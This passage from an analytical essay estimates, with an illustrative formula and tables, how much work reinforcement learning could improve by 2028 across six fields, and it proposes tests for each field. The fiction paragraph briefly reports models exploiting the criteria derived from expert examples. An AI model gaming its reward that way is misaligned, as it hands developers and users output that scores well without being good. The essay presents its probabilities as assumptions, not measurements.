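A short calculation shows how these views lead to a forecast. Its inputs are illustrative. Suppose 20% of all work consists of tasks that already have good graders, such as much of programming. Another 50% consists of office tasks that simulated workplaces or rubrics might grade, and the last 30% is open-ended work such as strategy. For each class, *s* is its share of all work, *c* is the chance of a usable reward by a given date, and *t* is the chance that transfer suffices without one. Then:

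trainable share = sum of *s* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *t*) over all classes

Let *c* be 1 for tasks with graders, 0.6 for office tasks and 0.1 for open-ended work, and let *t* be 0.2. Office tasks then contribute 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 34% of all work. The table compares the results under these assumptions with those for stronger transfer and for better graders.

| Assumptions | Tasks with graders | Office tasks | Open-ended work | Trainable share |
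|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1, 0.6, 0.1; *t* = 0.2 | 20% | 34% | 8% | 62% |
| Stronger transfer: *t* = 0.7 | 20% | 44% | 22% | 86% |
| Better graders: *c* = 1, 0.9, 0.6; *t* = 0.2 | 20% | 46% | 20% | 86% |

Stronger transfer and better graders can produce the same total, so two people can agree on 86% for different reasons. Someone who shares Amodei's confidence in transfer would expect models to improve at strategy even without a way to grade it, while someone who relies on model judges, as in *AI 2027*, would expect improvement only after the judges became trustworthy. Greenblatt's observations suggest using a lower *t* for open-ended work. Setting *t* to 0.7 for office tasks and 0.2 for open-ended work lowers the total in the second row to 72%.

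The 62% is also an average of very different outcomes. If each class becomes trainable all at once or not at all, independently of the other classes, there is a 23% chance that only the tasks with existing graders are trainable and a 19% chance that all tasks are.

Even if 86% of tasks were trainable, the share of jobs made up entirely of trainable tasks would be far lower. If every job combined ten tasks chosen at random, that share would be only 22% (0.86^10). If 62% of tasks were trainable, it would be under 1%. Real jobs group similar tasks together, which raises these shares, but one untrainable task is still enough to keep a person involved.

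"Trainable" also means only that training can keep improving the model's work. A company still has to pay for the training, and the model has to become reliable enough to use. Customers then have to adopt it, which Amodei says is delayed by things such as legal reviews and security permissions. Employment could still fall before AI can do any whole job, if one person takes over the remaining tasks of several colleagues.

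### Six kinds of work

The same method applies to single fields. The question here is whether, by the end of 2028, training will be able to keep improving a model's work, as judged by independent experts. The values of *c* and *t* are again illustrative. They reflect the evidence on each reward, but nobody has measured them. The last column shows how much of the total chance depends on transfer.

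| Field | Best available reward | *c* | *t* | Chance of being trainable | Part due to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Program that compares the books with correct ones | 0.9 | 0.5 | 95% | 5% |
| Legal drafting | Programs plus a model applying lawyers' criteria | 0.6 | 0.4 | 76% | 21% |
| Clinical advice | Strong model applying doctors' criteria | 0.5 | 0.4 | 70% | 29% |
| Experimental chemistry | Laboratory measurements, with simulations for practice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 51% | 41% |
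| Company strategy | Results of simulated and real businesses | 0.1 | 0.2 | 28% | 64% |
| Full-length fiction | Judge trained on expert prose and experts' choices | 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% | 32% |

**Accounting** is the closest of the six to programming. An agent can check whether the accounts balance, so it can correct some of its mistakes as it works. The reward is weakest where the books contain estimates, such as how many unpaid invoices a company will collect. The forecast should fall if agents that close the books correctly in simulated companies make serious errors in real ones, whose records contain exceptions that the simulations left out.

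**Legal drafting** has no good check for a missing clause that nobody thought to ask for, and the omission may surface only in a dispute years later. Greenblatt thinks the kind of judgement needed to notice such a gap transfers poorly. Lawyers could test this by planting types of defect that appear in no training rubric. If each new model catches more of them, *t* should be higher.

In **clinical advice**, the greatest danger is still an error that the rubric's writer did not foresee. Models learn a lot of medicine in pre-training, so transfer mainly has to make them careful to check doses and ask for missing facts. A trial could randomly assign patients to doctors who do or don't see the model's advice. The forecast would rise if patients whose doctors saw the advice had better health, and fall if the model scored high on rubrics but had no effect on health.

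Training in **experimental chemistry** could use a model judge instead of slow, expensive measurements, but Toner notes that nothing guarantees the judge's assessment of a proposed synthesis would match what happens in the laboratory. Greenblatt argues that a model would need the research taste of top experts to use expensive experiments better than they do, and he thinks that is at least several years away at the current rate. He also thinks that skill from cheaper tasks might carry over without much difficulty, and the forecast depends heavily on whether it does. To test this, chemists could compete against a model trained mostly in simulations, with both sides allowed the same number of physical experiments. A clear win for the model would justify a much higher *t*.

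**Company strategy** depends most on transfer, because its reward is the weakest of the six domains. Automated AI research could produce better simulations, but it wouldn't make real customers respond sooner. Wiblin says he would revise his views considerably if the AI-run shops turned a profit and competed successfully with human managers. One shop could profit by luck, so the best evidence would come from comparing dozens of AI-run shops with similar shops run by people.

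**Fiction** has expert examples to learn from, but models learn to exploit the criteria that developers derive from those examples. There is little sign that training on mathematics or code helps. In late November 2026, Zvi still called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing in *AI #196*. The same issue reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean. If both claims hold up, even extraordinary skill at checkable work has done little to improve AI prose. The forecast should rise if literary experts, reading blind, begin to prefer whole novels by a model trained with RL to new novels by professional writers.
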